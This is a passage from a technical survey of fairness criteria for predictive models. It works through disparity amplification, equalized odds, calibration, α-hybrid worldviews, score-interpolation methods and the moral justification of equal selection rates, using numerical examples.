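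The bound does not determine which group bears the errors. With groups of 1,000 and r at 30%, the best model makes 100 errors in each group. With r at 40%, the best model makes no errors in the first group and wrongly flags 200 people in the second. Both models have a construct accuracy of 90%. To prove that a model can reach the bound, Yeom and Tschantz use one that, like the second model, makes no errors in one group.

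They also warn that enforcing demographic parity can itself be discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had thrown out the results of a genuine job-related test because performance differed by race.

### Equalized odds

For yes/no predictions, a short calculation shows why equalized odds prevents amplification under WYSIWYG. Since the label equals the construct, a model that passes flags the same share a of people with Y' = 1 in both groups, and the same share b of people with Y' = 0. If p is a group's rate of Y' = 1, the model flags a share b + (a − b)p of that group. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

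output disparity = |a − b| × construct disparity.

Both a and b are between 0 and 1, so |a − b| is at most 1 and the output disparity cannot exceed the construct disparity. Yeom and Tschantz prove the same result for any number of categories. The condition about optimal models is simpler, because a perfect predictor has Ŷ = Y' = Y and so makes no errors against the label in either group.

Without WYSIWYG, the same calculation guarantees only that the output disparity is no larger than the disparity in the *label*. The earlier model that flagged 70% of people with a record and 20% of people without one has an output disparity of 4.5 points, half the nine-point gap in the records. If both groups really reoffend at the same rate, the construct has no disparity, so these 4.5 points are amplification.

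A model that reproduces the records perfectly also passes equalized odds. Whether it amplifies a disparity depends on how many people reoffended. The table assumes, as before, that everyone with a record reoffended.

| Actual reoffenders in A and B | Construct disparity | Output disparity | Amplification | Construct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 and 150 | 9 points | 9 points | No | 100% |
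| 300 and 300 | 0 points | 9 points | Yes | 89.5% |
| 300 and 500 | 20 points | 9 points | No | 79.5% |

Each group has 300 reoffenders and the construct disparity is zero, but the model produces an output disparity of nine points. Passing equalized odds did not prevent this because the test compared predictions with the records rather than with actual reoffending.

In the last row, more people reoffend in B, yet the model flags more people in A. This does not count as amplification under the criterion, because total variation distance measures only the size of a gap, not its direction. Group skew has the same weakness.

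An optimal model can also fail equalized odds when WYSIWYG is false. If 300 people reoffend in each group, a perfect predictor flags exactly those people. When its predictions are compared with the records, its false positive rates are 7.9% in A (60 of 760) and 17.6% in B (150 of 850), so it fails equalized odds.

### Predictive parity

Predictive parity exchanges the roles of the label and the prediction, and this reverses the guarantee. Let c be the share of flagged people who have Y = 1 and e the share of unflagged people who do. A yes/no model that passes has the same c and the same e in both groups, so

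label disparity = |c − e| × output disparity.

The output disparity is therefore at least as large as the label disparity. If WYSIWYG holds and base rates differ, a yes/no model with predictive parity amplifies the disparity unless |c − e| is 1, which happens only when the flag completely determines the label.

Predictive parity puts almost no upper limit on output disparity. Yeom and Tschantz construct a model that nearly always outputs a person's group, and prove that it can satisfy predictive parity whatever the base rates, as long as every label value occurs in both groups. With the recorded base rates of 24% and 15%, such a model could flag 95% of A and 5% of B. It passes if, in each group, 24.5% of the people flagged and 14.5% of the rest have a record. Its output disparity is 90 percentage points, ten times the gap in the records.

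The COMPAS figures show a milder version of the same pattern. The corrected data imply that about 57% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants had a higher-risk score, a gap of about 25 points, while rearrest rates differed by 13 points. At ProPublica's cut-off, COMPAS therefore amplified the disparity under WYSIWYG, and amplified it more under WAE. Denying amplification would require believing that the two groups' true rates of reoffending differ by at least 25 points.

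### Calibration and the effect of a threshold

Calibration requires each score to be the correct probability, which rules out the model that outputs a person's group. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate. Under WYSIWYG, the difference between the groups' average scores therefore equals the construct disparity.

But users often act on a threshold instead of an average, since a college, for example, must either admit or reject each applicant. Yeom and Tschantz give an example of how much difference this makes. Two groups each have a base rate of 50%, and the label is accurate. The model gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.5. In the second group, it gives everyone with Y = 1 a score of 0.5 + ε. People with Y = 0 in that group get a score of 0 with probability 2ε / (0.5 + ε), and 0.5 + ε otherwise.

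Let ε be 0.01 and let each group have 1,000 people:

| | Score of 0 | Score of 0.50 | Score of 0.51 | Selected at a threshold of 0.505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second group | about 20 | 0 | about 980 | about 980 |

The scores are calibrated, since Y = 1 for half of the people with a score of 0.50, 500 of the 980 with a score of 0.51, and none of those with a score of 0. Both groups have an average score of 0.5, and the construct disparity is zero. Yet a threshold of 0.505 selects nobody from one group and about 98% of the other. For this reason, Yeom and Tschantz prefer equalized odds under the WYSIWYG worldview, whereas Reuben Binns pairs it with calibration.

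Total variation distance would have shown the potential for a large disparity before anyone applied the threshold. The two groups have no score in common, so the distance between their score distributions is already at its maximum of 1. A threshold merges scores into two categories, which can never increase total variation distance but can increase the difference between averages.

An ordinary model can amplify a disparity. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company that had hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. If gender is the only feature, the best score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a threshold of 0.5, the company then rejects all the women and hires all the men. The resulting gap is 100 percentage points, of which two come from the past hiring data and 98 from the threshold.

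Plecko and Bareinboim extend this split between disparity already present in outcomes and disparity added by a threshold to models with more features and to individual causal routes from gender or race to the prediction. The split matters for *business necessity*, the US legal defence that lets an employer use a factor that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim want regulators to state whether the defence covers only the disparity already present in outcomes or also the part that a threshold adds. However, their baseline is the recorded outcome, so they would treat past discrimination in the company's hiring as inherited disparity. Yeom and Tschantz would instead compare the hires with the numbers of men and women who were truly suitable.

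Plecko and Bareinboim also write that a threshold can undo demographic parity. This is true if parity means only that the groups have equal average scores. The usual definition requires the groups to have the same distribution of scores, so the same share of each group is above any threshold.

### The best available model

The condition about optimal models covers only perfect predictors. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that these are rare, because the features, the data or the algorithm will usually fall short. A more practical standard would require a fairness criterion to allow the most accurate model possible with the available features. Under WYSIWYG, equalized odds does not meet that standard, and the best available model may amplify a disparity.

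Suppose the features divide people into two risk levels, with reoffending rates of 60% and 20%, and the label is accurate. Half of the 1,000 people in group A are at the higher level, compared with a quarter of group B. The most accurate rule flags everyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 500 | 250 |
| People at 20% risk, none flagged | 500 | 750 |
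| Reoffenders | 400 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (75%) | 150 (50%) |
| Others flagged | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

The rule treats people with the same estimated risk identically, whatever their group. It still fails equalized odds, and turns a construct disparity of 10 points into an output disparity of 25. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) regard such failures as a flaw in the error-rate tests, because a rule that holds everyone to the same standard will generally have unequal error rates when the groups' distributions of risk differ. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also starts from the established result that the most accurate classifier can violate fairness constraints.

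This is a serious objection to treating amplification as proof of discrimination. To reduce the gap to 10 points, the user would have to flag some lower-risk people in B or leave some higher-risk people in A unflagged. But the example also depends on weak features. With better information about each person, the same kind of rule would make fewer mistakes, and its output disparity would approach 10 points.

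How much the gap can grow depends on how informative the features are. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studies a case where 75% of people have Y = 1 and the features barely separate them from the rest. The most accurate classifier then predicts 1 for almost everyone. The paper measures amplification across labels rather than groups, but its formula can be applied to each group separately. If 75% of one group and 25% of another had Y = 1, with features as weak as in the paper's example, the most accurate classifier for each group would predict 1 for about 99% of the first group and 1% of the second.

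Some amplification is avoidable. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent, a common training method, gives weak features too much importance when training data are scarce. Removing selected features from an image classifier eliminated 95% of the bias in its predictions, and across their experiments such changes did not reduce accuracy.

These results support the limited role that Yeom and Tschantz give their criterion. They see amplification as a reason to look for a cause, which may be a faulty algorithm, a bad label or poor features. They deliberately offer no algorithm for removing amplification, because that would leave the cause in place and might create a model that discriminates in another way.

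### Unfairness without amplification

A model can also be plainly unfair without amplifying any disparity. In another example from Yeom and Tschantz, half of each group has Y' = 1, and the model computes Ŷ = Y' XOR Z, so it outputs the construct when Z = 0 and its opposite when Z = 1. With 1,000 people per group, it selects the 500 qualified people in the first group and the 500 unqualified people in the second. Both groups have a positive rate of 50%, so there is no output disparity and no amplification, even though the model is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second, which gives it a construct accuracy of 50%.

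This model satisfies demographic parity. It would violate equalized odds if the label were accurate, because the false positive rate is 0% in one group and 100% in the other.

Equal misclassification rates cannot replace the criterion. If the model outputs Z, it is wrong about half of each group, but it selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Yeom and Tschantz consider adapting their criterion to disparity in misclassification rates by replacing Ŷ with a variable C that is 1 when the prediction is correct. The gap in C between the groups is then the gap in their misclassification rates. They leave open what difference between the groups could justify such a gap, since a difference in Y' may not justify it.

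The criterion applies only to a model's outputs, so it also does not detect a model that internally reconstructs a protected attribute and uses it. Amplification is also sometimes fair, because a programme that corrects a historical wrong may rightly favour an oppressed group by more than the construct disparity. Yeom and Tschantz suggest that choosing a construct with that history in mind can sometimes resolve the conflict, but a goal such as adequate representation concerns a group as a whole and cannot be expressed as a quality of each person.

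### Numerical constructs

The basic definition accepts an output disparity whenever the construct disparity is at least as large, even if the two are unrelated. A college could choose applicants by a trait that is unrelated to ability but more common in one group. If the groups differed enough in ability, this would not count as amplification under the definition.

Yeom and Tschantz therefore give a stronger definition, which also works when the construct is a number. It requires a yes/no prediction. Let ℓ(y') be the probability of a positive prediction for people whose construct is y', taking both groups together. Let ρ be the steepest rate at which ℓ changes, so that |ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)| is never more than ρ times the distance between u and v. The model amplifies disparity if

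d_tv(Ŷ | Z = 0, Ŷ | Z = 1) > ρ × d_em(Y' | Z = 0, Y' | Z = 1).

Here d_em is the earthmover distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose a college could measure true ability on a scale from 0 to 4, and each extra point raised an applicant's chance of admission by 20 percentage points. If the groups' abilities are half a point apart in earthmover distance, the definition permits admission rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. Rescaling ability to run from 0 to 100 would not change this limit, because the distance would become 25 times as large and ρ one twenty-fifth as large. If admission did not depend on ability, ρ would be zero and the definition would permit no disparity.

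For a categorical construct with every two different categories at distance 1, any model that amplifies disparity under the basic definition also does so under the stronger one. With the stronger definition, demographic parity still rules out amplification under any worldview, and equalized odds still rules it out under WYSIWYG. The model that computes Y' XOR Z still doesn't count as amplifying disparity, because its output disparity is zero.

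The difficulty comes when ℓ is a step function, meaning that it jumps at some level of ability. No finite ρ can then cover the jump, so the permitted disparity is infinite and the definition can never find amplification. The following invented college has such a jump at an ability of 3:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted with ability of 3 or more | 340 of 500 | 200 of 400 |
| Admitted with ability below 3 | 260 of 500 | 180 of 600 |
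| Admitted in total | 600 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 |

The college favours A at both levels of ability, and the admission rates differ by 22 points. But for the two groups combined, the chance of admission jumps from 40% to 60% at an ability of 3, so nothing is wrong by this definition.

Yeom and Tschantz suggest replacing each value of the construct with ℓ(y'), the overall chance of a positive prediction at that value. In the example, everyone with an ability of 3 or more gets 0.6 and everyone else gets 0.4. The groups' averages are 0.50 and 0.48, and their earthmover distance is 0.02. Because ρ is 1 on this new scale, the definition now permits a difference of only two percentage points, so the 22-point gap counts as amplification. The college could not calculate this from its records alone, because ℓ depends on true ability.

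## Choosing a fairness measure by worldview, and positions between the two

Yeom and Tschantz used disparity amplification to match each worldview with a measure that an analyst can compute. Other researchers generally match WAE with demographic parity, but for WYSIWYG they have proposed individual fairness, calibration and equalized odds.

### Why the matches for WYSIWYG differ

In 2016 Friedler and colleagues started from comparisons between individuals and paired WYSIWYG with individual fairness, since accurate records show which people are similar.

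Their 2021 version also links WYSIWYG to error-rate measures, but for a different reason. An error rate counts mistakes against the recorded label, so using one assumes the label is correct. Calibration relies on the label too, so this reasoning does not favour error rates over calibration, and the 2021 version puts both under WYSIWYG.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, prefers calibration. As Yeom and Tschantz summarise his reason, no applicant does worse than a less qualified one if calibrated scores accurately describe how qualified the applicants are. Their own premise is that predictions should differ between groups by no more than the construct does, even after someone applies a threshold. Under WYSIWYG, equalized odds guarantees this, but calibration does not.

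Whether a model passes over people for less qualified ones depends on what "qualified" means. In Yeom and Tschantz's example of a calibrated model, everyone in the first group scored 0.50, about 980 people in the second group scored 0.51, and only those 980 met the threshold for selection. If being qualified means having a higher score, nobody lost out to a less qualified person. If it means having Y' = 1, 500 qualified people in the first group lost out to about 480 unqualified people in the second.

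Equalized odds can in turn violate Binns's premise. When the groups' risks are distributed differently, a user may have to treat people with the same estimated risk differently to equalise the error rates. So two people who fully trust the records can still disagree about which measure to use, because they have different views of what is unfair.

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

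Binns's wider aim is to show that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. He imagines an employer whose model favours men when it selects applicants for interview. After the employer adjusts the model, a man who misses out complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns thinks such disputes come from unstated assumptions about the purpose of the decision and the source of the unfairness. If the application forms understate women's ability, for instance, those women were better candidates than the man, and the adjustment treats equally able applicants alike. His complaint is much stronger if the forms are accurate.

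Binns also argues that individual fairness is, in one sense, a special case of group fairness, because a model gives the same output to everyone with the same features. Even an individually fair model therefore generalises across people, and someone who wants a judge to consider each case on its own merits would object to that as well.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) quotes his conclusion that "Consistency and egalitarianism themselves do not conflict at the level of principle". Consistency here is Aristotle's idea of treating like cases alike, and egalitarianism is the usual motive for group fairness. The guide's summary that the two ideas are the same is a stronger claim than the passage it quotes. Friedler and colleagues take the opposite view in the 2021 version of their framework, where they hold that individual and group fairness have fundamentally different goals.

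Binns seems right that stating a worldview removes many apparent conflicts, but some remain in practice. WAE is an assumption about whole groups. Suppose application forms understate women's ability by two points on average, but by four points for some women and not at all for others. Adding two points to every woman's score would equalise the groups, but it would also rank some women above equally able men and other women below them.

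### A measure and an algorithm can rest on different assumptions

The 2021 version adds that the choice of measure implies an assumption about the target, while the choice of algorithm implies one about the features. Simple pairings of worldviews with measures leave out this distinction.

Suppose a college trains a model on unmodified survey scores, with a constraint that equalises admission rates across groups. The college assumes WAE for success at university by choosing demographic parity, and WYSIWYG for grit by using the scores as they are. Friedler and colleagues see no contradiction in this and say that many algorithms combine the two assumptions. Algorithms that first edit the features to make the groups alike assume WAE for the features too. Algorithms that equalise error rates on unmodified data assume WYSIWYG for both the features and the outcome.

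However, a user's choice of method does not always show what they believe. In the earlier admissions example, group A had survey scores of 5 and 8 and group B had 3 and 6. A college could add two points to B's scores and admit everyone above 7. Or it could leave the scores unchanged and admit those above 7 in A and above 5 in B. Both methods admit the same two people, although the first counts as correcting the features and the second as trusting them.

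### The pairing as a lookup rule

Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) wrote *AI Fairness* as a software developer's guide to AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit, which then offered 77 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias. They tell developers to use demographic parity metrics under WAE and equalized odds metrics under WYSIWYG. They place several other metrics between the two worldviews, including the gap in false positive rates alone and the gap in false discovery rates (the share of flagged people who have Y = 0).

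These other metrics do not really lie in between. A model that reproduces the police records in the first invented example makes no errors against the label, so it has no gap on any of these metrics. But it still passes on the whole nine-point gap in the records. Someone who thought half of that gap was real would want a measure that permits a gap of 4.5 points, and none of these metrics sets such a limit.

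The book's example of a worldview has a different problem, because it concerns trust in a *feature*, while equalized odds compares predictions with the *label*. The example uses SAT scores to predict success in college. WYSIWYG users trust the scores to compare applicants' ability, while WAE users suspect structural bias. If the label is graduation, a university could distrust the SAT but trust its graduation records, and equalized odds might then suit it well.

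Mahoney and colleagues recommend using several metrics, chosen with experts and stakeholders, and call the toolkit a starting point for a broader discussion. Two applied papers show how easily the rule can replace that discussion.

Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, choose a measure for software that predicts which students need help. They define WYSIWYG as Y = Y', and say that the construct space would hold the grade a student should have received without discrimination. They also accept that grading is biased, which makes WYSIWYG false under these definitions. They adopt it anyway, arguing that once teachers have set the earlier grades, those grades explain any differences in the final average. This is a reason to think that the features predict the label, but not that the label matches the construct.

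Dunkelau and Duong also infer, from another paper's decision diagram, that a reliable label corresponds to WYSIWYG and an unreliable one to WAE. But an unreliable label does not imply WAE, because the records can be wrong even when the groups do differ, as in the earlier case of 300 and 500 actual reoffenders.

Equalized odds may still suit Dunkelau and Duong's purpose. The software flags students for support, so an accurate prediction is the best result for every student. They expect more minority students to be at risk, and equalized odds lets the support reach more of them. If the construct is whether a student will reach the average that a master's programme requires, biased grading does not make the label wrong, because the programme uses the same grades. The label would be much less suitable for judging who deserves a place.

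Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, use measures from both worldviews. They compared more than 100 models, some of them first trained on unlabelled data, on three datasets about people. They classify the ratio of positive rates as a WAE measure and four error ratios as hybrid measures. They score each ratio by its distance from 1 and count a distance below 0.2 as fair.

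Using both kinds of measure does not avoid the choice of worldview. For example, death in hospital is reliably recorded. If 10% of one group and 20% of another die there, a perfect predictor's positive rates have a ratio of 0.5. That is 0.5 away from parity, so the predictor counts as unfair on that measure. Yfantidou and colleagues report fairness gains of up to 30% with a 2% loss in performance. A gain on their scale could come from more equal errors or from more equal positive rates, and a person with a firm worldview would not value both.

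### The α-hybrid worldview

Yeom and Tschantz define a family of worldviews between WAE and WYSIWYG. Under the **α-hybrid worldview**, the construct disparity is a fraction α of the label disparity, where α is between 0 and 1:

d_tv(Y' | Z = 0, Y' | Z = 1) = α × d_tv(Y | Z = 0, Y | Z = 1).

The matching **α-disparity test** limits the output disparity to the same amount:

d_tv(Ŷ | Z = 0, Ŷ | Z = 1) ≤ α × d_tv(Y | Z = 0, Y | Z = 1).

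If the worldview is true, the right-hand side equals the construct disparity. A model that passes therefore cannot amplify that disparity, and a perfect predictor passes with a disparity equal to the limit.

When α is 0, the worldview is WAE and the test is demographic parity. When α is 1, it is weaker than WYSIWYG, because the two disparities can be equal even if many individual labels are wrong. Yeom and Tschantz could have made the α = 1 case match WYSIWYG by splitting the construct into one part that is equal across groups and another that is recorded accurately. They decided against it because many real differences between groups are hard to observe.

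Any model that satisfies equalized odds also passes the test with α = 1, but the reverse is not true. Yeom and Tschantz suggest that the looser test may allow more useful models, since a single risk threshold for everyone generally fails equalized odds. But a single threshold can fail the looser test too. In the earlier example with risk levels of 60% and 20%, it turned a 10-point label disparity into a 25-point output disparity.

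Suppose groups A and B again have 1,000 people each. In A, 300 people reoffend and police record 240 of them. In B, 240 reoffend and police record 120. The actual reoffending rates are 30% and 24%, a difference of 6 points, and the recorded rates are 24% and 12%, a difference of 12 points. Half of the recorded disparity is real, so α = 0.5. The table shows the results when an analyst runs the test with other values of α.

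| α used in the test | Largest output disparity allowed | Result when the true α is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | No amplification, but construct accuracy is at most 97% |
| 0.25 | 3 points | No amplification, but construct accuracy is at most 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 6 points | No amplification, and a perfect predictor passes |
| 1 | 12 points | A model can pass while amplifying the disparity by 6 points |

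The caps come from a theorem of Yeom and Tschantz. If the true value is α and the analyst uses a smaller value α′, construct accuracy is at most

1 − ½(α − α′) × d_tv(Y | Z = 0, Y | Z = 1).

With demographic parity, α′ is 0 and the cap is 1 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.12, or 97%. A model can reach it by flagging 27% of each group, but it then misses 30 reoffenders in A and wrongly flags 30 people in B. If α′ is too large, a model can pass while overstating the real disparity. With α′ = 1, a model that reproduces the records passes, although it doubles that disparity.

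Few real models approach 97%, so the cap alone does not show that demographic parity would make an ordinary model perform worse. Like the disparity amplification criterion, the test also ignores the direction of the disparity, so a model that flagged 24% of A and 30% of B would pass at α = 0.5.

The tutorial in *AI Fairness* shows how analysts can choose a value of α without noticing. It starts with census data in which the share of people with a high income, the favourable label, is 10.5 percentage points higher for white people than for others. An algorithm edits the data until the gap is 5.1 points. A model that reproduced the edited labels would pass the α-disparity test on the original labels at α = 0.49. Mahoney and colleagues call the edit very effective, but they do not estimate how much of the original gap was real.

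### Where α leaves its range

An analyst needs the construct disparity to calculate α, but the records do not show it. She could try different detection rates. The next table keeps the recorded rates at 24% and 12% and assumes that police record 80% of A's reoffenders, so A's actual rate stays at 30%.

| Share of B's reoffenders with a record | Actual rate in B | Construct disparity | α |
|---|---|---|---|
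| 80% | 15% | 15 points | 1.25 |
| 60% | 20% | 10 points | 0.83 |
| 50% | 24% | 6 points | 0.5 |
| 40% | 30% | 0 points | 0 |
| 30% | 40% | 10 points, with B higher | 0.83 |

In the first row, α is outside the allowed range even though police treat the two groups alike. If police miss the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the recorded gap is smaller than the real one and α is above 1. This kind of under-recording is probably common. α also does not identify which group has the higher rate, since it is 0.83 both in a case where A reoffends more and in a case where B does.

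Unequal detection can also almost completely hide a difference between groups. Suppose 200 people reoffend in A and 300 in B, and police again record 80% and 50% of them. The actual reoffending rates are 20% and 30%, but the recorded rates are 16% and 15%. The construct disparity is 10 points and the label disparity is 1 point, so α = 10.

With recorded rates of 16% and 15%, even the loosest allowed test, with α = 1, permits an output disparity of only one point. A perfect predictor has a disparity of 10 points, so it fails. By the same formula, any model that passes has a construct accuracy of at most 95.5%. Yet an analyst who saw these rates would have little reason to worry, because the groups look nearly equal and demographic parity and equalized odds hardly conflict. If the two recorded rates were exactly equal, no value of α would fit.

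The test is designed to detect gaps that are too large, and here the gap is too small. This matters most when people who are flagged receive help, as in the health-cost study, where the difference in spending was much smaller than the difference in illness. A programme that selected patients from both groups at nearly equal rates would leave many people in the sicker group without care, yet it would pass both the α-disparity test and the disparity amplification criterion.

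### Moving scores part of the way

*Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) presents a method that changes scores instead of testing them. Its parameter θ runs from 0 (WYSIWYG), which leaves every score unchanged, to 1 (WAE), which gives all groups the same score distribution. This is the opposite direction to α.

The method first finds a compromise distribution, the *barycentre*, which has the smallest total squared Wasserstein distance from the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. It then finds the cheapest map T from each group's scores to the barycentre, where the cost of a move is its squared length. For a single score, T preserves rank, so the middle applicant in a group moves to the middle of the barycentre. Someone with a raw score x receives

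(1 − θ)x + θT(x).

Zehlike and colleagues prove that setting θ = 1 equalises the groups with the smallest possible squared change to the scores. It also leaves the order of applicants within each group unchanged.

In their example, two equally large groups apply to a college that admits the top half of all applicants. Group A's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and group B's from 0.5 to 1. The two distributions have the same shape, so their barycentre runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The table uses evenly spread scores and adds a bank that lends to everyone with a score above 0.7.

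| θ | College admits from A and B | Bank lends to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% and 100% | 0% and 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% and 75% | 0% and 35% |
| 1 | 50% and 50% | 10% and 10% |

At the college, raising θ steadily narrows the gap between the groups' admission rates, and a θ of about 0.89 is enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. At the bank, half the correction gets nobody in A a loan, and the full correction achieves parity mostly by refusing people in B. The bank could lower its cut-off, but the example shows that θ's effect on people also depends on the decision rule.

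The bank's result also depends on using the barycentre as the target. WAE implies that the groups are equal, but not at what level. If B's scores were accurate and only A's were too low, both groups should have B's distribution, and 60% of each should get loans. Dwork and colleagues use the advantaged group's distribution as the target, which would give that result. Zehlike and colleagues prefer the barycentre because it does not impose one group's distribution on the others and stays closest to the raw scores. Staying close to the raw scores is less of an advantage the less one trusts them.

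The correction can give very different scores to individuals who started out nearly equal. The best applicant in A and the worst in B both have raw scores of about 0.5, but with θ = 1 the first gets 0.75 and the second 0.25. Zehlike and colleagues describe this as the trade-off that group fairness requires and the reason affirmative action remains so contentious. They also warn that if a usually disadvantaged group scores above the barycentre, a high θ takes away part of its lead.

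In a test on 100,000 synthetic people in six groups, ranking quality, measured with most weight on the top places, fell by at most 3.9% for θ = 0.5 and 10.1% for θ = 1. Equality was harder to achieve than the theory suggests. Even with θ = 1, the most disadvantaged group reached four-fifths of its proportional share only when the selection included the top 91,000 people. The theory assumes continuous scores, and Zehlike and colleagues caution that the method works poorly for groups that are small or whose scores vary little.

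### Interpolating between measures that all trust the label

*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) applies the same mathematics to the three conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible. Its method, FAIM, constructs three new score distributions for each group. One is calibrated, one equalises the scores of people with Y = 0 across groups, and one does the same for people with Y = 1. The user gives the three conditions weights that sum to 1, and FAIM moves each group's scores to the weighted barycentre of its three distributions.

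For low-stakes loans, where a wrongful refusal may do more harm than a default, Zehlike and colleagues suggest weights of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for equal treatment of people who would repay and 0.15 for equal treatment of people who would default. If the three distributions would give an applicant risk scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50, her new score is the weighted average, 0.38. The result satisfies each condition only in part. They cannot rule out that a mixture makes all three worse, though they did not see this in their experiments.

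All three of FAIM's conditions use the recorded label, so FAIM does not move between WAE and WYSIWYG. Its developers acknowledge that it does not undo a biased mapping from construct to observation, and advise using it only where the label is reliable enough. On the COMPAS data, it changed the classification only of people near the cut-off. Before FAIM was applied, the model's accuracy among defendants with a score of 5 was 47%. The developers recommend abandoning the model, since it seems "futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing".

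### Who should set the parameter

In 2017 Zehlike and colleagues wanted a broad democratic debate about θ, and ideally guidance from legislators. An impartial party would then set the value and convert the scores before the bank or college saw them. That party could be a government agency or a private firm like a financial auditor, although either might have conflicts of interest. They also wanted a person to review the new ranking, because the Court of Justice of the European Union does not allow an automatic and unconditional preference for candidates from a protected group at the selection stage.

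The paper on FAIM leaves more to the decision-maker, who chooses the weights within the limits of the law. Zehlike and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce discrimination and achieve sufficient accuracy, but does not specify how to trade one off against the other. Letting the decision-maker choose is practical, but a bank that sets its own weights can choose the ones that cost it least.

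The right person to choose θ also depends on what θ represents. The 2017 paper gives a factual reason for a high θ, that the data are probably biased, and a reason based on values, that the decision shapes people's prospects for years or meets a basic need, as with university places or housing. A θ of 0.5 could mean that half of the gap is an error, or that the whole gap is real but society wants to halve its effect. Better data could refute the first claim but would have no bearing on the second.

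By contrast, α is purely factual once someone has defined the construct. Dunkelau and Duong write that social research and public discourse would have to approximate its value. Research can approximate it where a second measure of the construct exists. Public debate can settle which offences should count and whether a decision-maker should make up for a real difference, but it cannot reveal how many reoffenders the police missed.

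## Innate potential, realised ability and the moral case for equal rates

Friedler and colleagues used one axiom, WAE, for both the factual claim that groups are equal in the construct and the moral demand to treat them as if they were. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this makes the construct space merge what people could have become with what they can do now. They separate the two to ask when morality requires equal selection rates (demographic parity).

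### Two stages at which a gap can arise

Hertweck and colleagues place a **potential space** before the construct space. It contains innate potential, such as a disposition to extroversion that could help someone become a good salesperson. The construct space contains only realised abilities, such as how well a candidate can sell when she applies for a job. They take the distinction from the philosopher John Rawls, who separated native endowments from the abilities people develop from them.

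**Life's bias** arises between potential and ability. It consists of inequalities in circumstances, such as schooling or parents' income and connections, that can give people with the same potential very different abilities. The term does not imply that the inequalities are unjust. **Measurement bias**, their name for structural bias, arises between ability and the record of it.

WAE then splits into two worldviews:

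- **Equal in potential**: all groups have the same innate potential, so without life's bias they would have the same abilities.
- **Equal in ability**: all groups have the same realised abilities now, whatever the records show.

Groups can be equal in innate potential but not in realised ability, or the reverse. For example, extra medical care might make a group with a higher inherited risk of some disease as healthy as everyone else.

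The main example is a company that hires salespeople using CVs and interviews. Suppose two groups of candidates have equal potential, but their CV scores average 70 in group A and 60 in group B. The standardised tests listed on the CVs might understate the ability of everyone in B. Alternatively, families in B might have less money, so more of B's candidates took odd jobs instead of unpaid internships and learned less about selling. The table adds a case with both causes, and assumes for simplicity that each cause lowers every score in B by the same amount.

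| | Measurement bias only | Life's bias only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ability in A and B | 70 and 70 | 70 and 60 | 70 and 65 |
| Average CV score in A and B | 70 and 60 | 70 and 60 | 70 and 60 |
| Ability of someone in B with a CV score of 65 | 75 | 65 | 70 |

The company could close the gap in every case by adding ten points to B's scores. If the tests caused the gap, this makes the scores accurate and the company hires better salespeople. A better test would do the same. If the internships caused the gap, the added points make the company overestimate every candidate in B by ten points. Paid internships would deal with the cause, and training after hiring could make up for some of what the candidates missed.

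The scores are identical in all three columns, so the company cannot tell from them which remedy it needs. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), a paper on discrimination law, makes the same point about labels. It associates correcting measurement bias with formal equality, which holds everyone to the same standard, and trying to change an unequal status quo with substantive equality. It also argues that correcting measurement bias does not violate the principle of equal treatment, even though it requires some awareness of group membership. The stage at which a gap arises may therefore affect what the company can lawfully do about it.

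### From a mathematical rule to a moral one

Hertweck and colleagues conclude from Friedler and colleagues' work that a decision-maker should require equal selection rates if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups are equal in ability. The "if" comes from the theorem that equal rates guarantee non-discrimination under WAE. The "only if" comes mainly from the claim that equal rates are unfair under WYSIWYG, although that claim fails when WAE also holds.

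The rule gives no moral reason for equal rates, because Friedler and colleagues define fairness and non-discrimination purely in terms of distances. It also gives little support to someone who objects to the internship gap, because the groups there differ in ability and so the rule does not require equal rates.

Hertweck and colleagues use a lending example from Binns, in which women's credit records are worse than men's. The cause may be measurement bias, if lenders let men pay late, or life's bias, if women are more often single parents and so find it harder to repay. Hertweck and colleagues argue that it is unfair to disadvantage people because of errors in their records, since they are not responsible for those errors, and that the same reasoning applies to life's bias, since people are not responsible for the circumstances of their birth and upbringing.

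But people make choices, and theories of justice disagree about which inequalities are acceptable. Luck egalitarians accept only inequalities that people are responsible for. Rawls accepts inequalities that reflect native endowments and motivation, as long as social class at birth does not influence them and institutions give the worst-off the best possible prospects. Hertweck and colleagues therefore count only *unjust* life's bias. In its final form, the extended rule requires equal rates if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

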